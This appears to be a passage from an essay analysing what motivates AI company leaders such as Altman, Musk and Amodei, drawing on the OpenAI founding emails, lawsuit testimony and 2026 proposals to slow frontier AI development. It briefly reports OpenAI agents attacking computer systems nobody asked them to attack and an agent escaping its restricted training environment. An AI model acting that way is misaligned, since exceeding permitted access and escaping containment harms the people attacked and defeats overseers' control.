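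Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, stresses money. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Leaders also talk about helping people. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues gave the prospect of a much better world as the first of their two reasons for building superintelligence.

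Most leaders probably have several of these motives, so it helps to ask what each would lead them to do if it were the strongest.

| Strongest motive | What the leader should do |
|---|---|
| A longer life for oneself | Welcome any company that could get there soon and safely |
| Glory | Insist on leading, and resist sharing the credit |
| Profit | Keep a large share of the company and avoid costly delays |
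| Beating rival companies | Hurry when they gain ground, but accept limits that apply to all |
| Beating China | Refuse limits that would let China catch up |
| Curiosity | Join the best laboratory, whoever runs it |
| Confidence in one's own prudence | Seek control, and distrust others who have it |
| Helping other people | Be glad if somebody else delivers the benefits |

### Why Altman and Musk founded OpenAI

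On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. The exchange appears in *OpenAI email archives*, a collection of messages made public largely through Musk's later lawsuit.

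This email is better evidence than an interview because it was private and written before the company existed. Altman was also trying to recruit a rich donor, which gave him a reason to choose arguments that Musk would like. Even so, a wish for a longer life does not easily explain the email. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, and had set up Calico to study ageing. A man who mainly wanted to avoid death should have supported Google, and would have had a reason to compete only if he thought it would be careless or would keep the benefits to itself.

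The email fits a desire for glory better, because Altman wanted somebody other than Google to be first, and a month later he described the mission as creating "the first general AI". But he also proposed that a foundation own the technology, and that five people, including himself, decide how to use it when the right use wasn't obvious. That arrangement would suit a man who wanted glory, but also one who trusted his own judgement more than Google's.

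The alternatives the founders didn't try are also informative. A commenter on *OpenAI email archives* observes that people like Musk and Altman seldom seriously consider joining someone else's project to improve it. Altman had a public letter about regulation in mind, but in June 2015 he advised waiting to release it until the new laboratory was under way, when he expected more people to support it. Someone concerned only with safety might have released the letter before starting the laboratory.

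Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk placed the conversation in 2015, though his biographer Walter Isaacson dates it to 2013. The insult can't be the whole explanation, since Altman proposed the project. But Musk also expressed his fear of Google in private emails. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

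Yudkowsky and Soares say they told both men before OpenAI's launch that their plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research openly could also be dangerous, and Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within an hour that the company could become less open as it got closer to building AI. Five minutes later Musk answered, "Yup". Sutskever may have thought about the problem for months beforehand, but the exchange looks more like the optimism Yudkowsky and Soares describe than an effort to weigh anyone's lifespan against the risk.

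### The fight for control in 2017

By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computers, and they discussed turning OpenAI into a company that could raise the money. OpenAI (2024) published many of their messages from that period to answer Musk's lawsuit, so it had a reason to choose ones that made him look bad. The messages show that Musk wanted to be chief executive and hold 50 to 60% of the shares. Altman later testified that Musk had first asked for 90%, according to DW.

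The clearest sign of a desire for recognition is in an email that Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sent to Musk and Altman on 20 September. They reminded Musk that he had said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, although he also said he hated the job. Wanting the position despite hating the work may mean that he wanted the credit, but he may also have believed that a company runs badly when nobody knows who is in charge. Even if he did want credit, he wanted it during his lifetime, so the email is weak evidence of a legacy motive.

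Musk's proposal was less extreme than his critics suggest. A week earlier he had written that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He wanted a board that would grow to 12 or 16 people, on which he would have 25% of the influence. Sutskever and Brockman doubted that he would give up control once the company was close to success, and said they were worried about a dictatorship. Musk had expressed the same worry about Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind. Everyone in the dispute feared what someone else would do with the technology, as we would expect of people who trusted themselves to be careful with it.

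Money mattered too. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that this was why they hadn't challenged Musk sooner. This is unusually good evidence of a motive, because they said it privately and it reflected badly on them. According to OpenAI, Musk also said on a call that he didn't care about the shares for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. If he did, he wanted his stake in OpenAI to help fund the project that looks most like an attempt to leave a legacy. A desire for legacy could then have influenced his decisions about OpenAI, but so could a wish to protect humanity from extinction, which is also a reason to settle Mars.

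In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons kept changing, and asked whether building AI was truly his main motivation. If they couldn't tell what he wanted after working closely with him for almost two years, outsiders who infer it from a few interviews should be much less confident.

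Fortune (2026) reports that Altman testified about a "particularly hair-raising moment" in the negotiations, when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died. Musk replied that perhaps it should pass to his children. That answer would fit what Robert Jay Lifton called the biological kind of symbolic immortality. It is weak evidence of such a motive, though, because Musk didn't raise the subject, many owners leave their companies to their children, and the witness was the man Musk was suing. The answer is alarming because of who might inherit such power, but it doesn't show how much danger Musk would accept to get it.

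Musk lost the case when the judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The ruling did not establish why the people involved had acted as they did.

### Why Musk started xAI

Musk resigned as OpenAI's co-chair in February 2018. That December he told his former colleagues that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of mattering compared with Google was "0%. Not 1%". ChatGPT's success proved him wrong four years later. In March 2023 he started a competitor, xAI, and signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

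Musk says he had given up on stopping his rivals, though a cynic will say he wanted them to stop while he caught up. In June 2025 he said he had been dragging his feet because he didn't want to make the film *Terminator* real, but then realised that AI was coming whether he built it or not, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. *If Anyone Builds It* also quotes him as saying that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

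This remark comes closer to an existential motive than anything else Musk has said about AI. He has argued against very long lives, so he probably isn't after literal immortality. But someone who wants to witness a great event, like someone who wants a cure for ageing, needs it to happen before they die. Curiosity can therefore produce the same impatience as a fear of death. However, Musk didn't say he was hurrying AI along to see it, and he made the remark more than two years after founding xAI.

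Fear of careless profit-seekers doesn't explain well why Elon Musk founded xAI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he told the court AI must be kept away from anyone trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company. He might answer that he trusts himself with profits but not others. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that he resented his former partners for succeeding without him. Resentment, a desire for glory or a sincere belief in his own prudence would each have led him to start a rival company after ChatGPT came out, and we can't tell from his public remarks which one did.

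### The leaders who asked to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. We would expect a leader racing against his own death to resist such a delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) opens with his reasons for haste, which include his father's death and his own survival of an early-stage cancer that doctors couldn't have treated 50 years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. But he wants companies to slow down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He writes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

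By Amodei's own forecast, a delay like that might lead to a great many deaths, perhaps including those of people with cancers like his. He has more cause than most leaders to think about death, yet he asked for more time. The bereaved chief executives who cut their companies' investments had also become more cautious. One case can't establish a pattern, and Amodei is cured, so he may not feel that he has a deadline. He still wants AI to advance quickly and rejects a halt as neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

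Karpf notes that the request came from the leading company. A leader can gain from a general slowdown because rivals have less chance to overtake it. But Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind by Karpf's account, also responded favourably, and a company that is behind can hope to catch up while the leader waits. Self-interest can explain support from either position, so it predicts very little here. Amodei did, however, commit Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, whether or not its rivals did the same. That commitment is a burden on Anthropic and brings no obvious advantage over competitors, except perhaps in reputation.

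On 30 November, Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and that a company should have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control.

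Altman has put a large part of his money into living longer, so this is a striking promise. If he thought superintelligence was his only chance of avoiding death, he would be offering to give that chance up. But he gives up nothing until the choice arises, and a less powerful AI might find the medicines he wants. The proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to enforce it or describe what would happen to a company that broke it. The limits could also loosen as human abilities grew. Torres might see transhumanism in that clause, although better education and tools would raise human abilities too.

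An earlier decision is more informative because it put OpenAI at a disadvantage. The company says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the restricted environment where it was being trained, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost". Someone who cared only about profit or glory would have been reluctant to pause while rivals kept working. But after a serious accident, a company may also pause because it fears lawsuits, regulators and its own staff. Even a leader who wanted to live for centuries could have agreed to the pause, since an accident could kill him first. In Nick Bostrom's model of a rational person who wants only a longer life, a pause late in development is often the best choice.

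Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the shared metric. It measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower scores are better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the company's figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he acknowledged the figures would help competitors but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that.

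Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity was a poor basis for a limit. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that later teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay under the limit and still make its models more capable by doing more reinforcement learning. The objection is sound whatever Kaplan's motives, but a rival might also raise it against a measure that OpenAI had chosen, so the reply doesn't show whether Anthropic was protecting the public or its own position.

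Competition explains the form of both proposals well. Each company wants limits that apply to everyone, and OpenAI says that cautious laboratories would otherwise fall behind. Fear of death explains neither their timing nor their terms. The leaders asked for limits within months of alarming accidents, when nothing about their life expectancy is known to have changed.

### Who could overrule them

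AI leaders differ greatly in how free they are to act on a private motive. Musk held most of the votes at SpaceX before it went public, and SpaceX now owns xAI. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Shareholders who thought either man was taking dangerous risks could complain or sell, but they couldn't outvote him.

OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023. Sutskever, a board member, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman returned five days later, after employees protested. Nearly all of them had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered them jobs. Altman had far less formal control than Musk or Zuckerberg,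 but the board couldn't remove him without risking the company, so his staff's loyalty protected him almost as well as shares would have.

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, to choose a majority of the directors. The trust could therefore in principle bring in a board that would replace Amodei, but no public crisis has tested it. OpenAI's experience suggests that the outcome would depend less on the trust's legal powers than on whether employees and investors accepted its decision. A public share sale would add investors who bought shares for profit.

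The leaders with the most control aren't the ones with the strongest known wish for a longer life. Altman has invested heavily in longevity, but OpenAI's board was able to dismiss him, if only briefly. Musk could overrule almost anyone at SpaceX, but he thinks very long lives would harm society. The critics' explanation would be most worrying for a leader who had both Musk's voting control and Altman's investments in longevity.

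### Would another leader have chosen differently?

Two leadership changes at OpenAI came close to testing whether leaders' motives explain a company's decisions. Musk, who had wanted the most control, left in 2018. The remaining founders went on building AI, and in 2019 they created the profit-making arm they had discussed with him, so the company took much the same path under different control. In 2023 the board chose Emmett Shear, who had said that AI development should slow down a great deal, as interim chief executive. He held the post for about three days, too short a time to find out whether he could have slowed anything.

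The decision to build powerful AI at all seems the least likely to depend on one person. DeepMind was working on it five years before OpenAI existed, and other companies had the money and researchers to follow. A particular leader probably matters more for choices such as whether to pause after an accident, publish figures that help competitors, or let in outside evaluators. A more fearful or more vain person might well have made those choices differently, but the public record seldom shows who argued for what.

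Replacing a leader can also create another competitor. After leaving OpenAI, Musk founded xAI, Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Each could say that the world needed a safer or more trustworthy company than OpenAI, much as Altman had said about Google in 2015.
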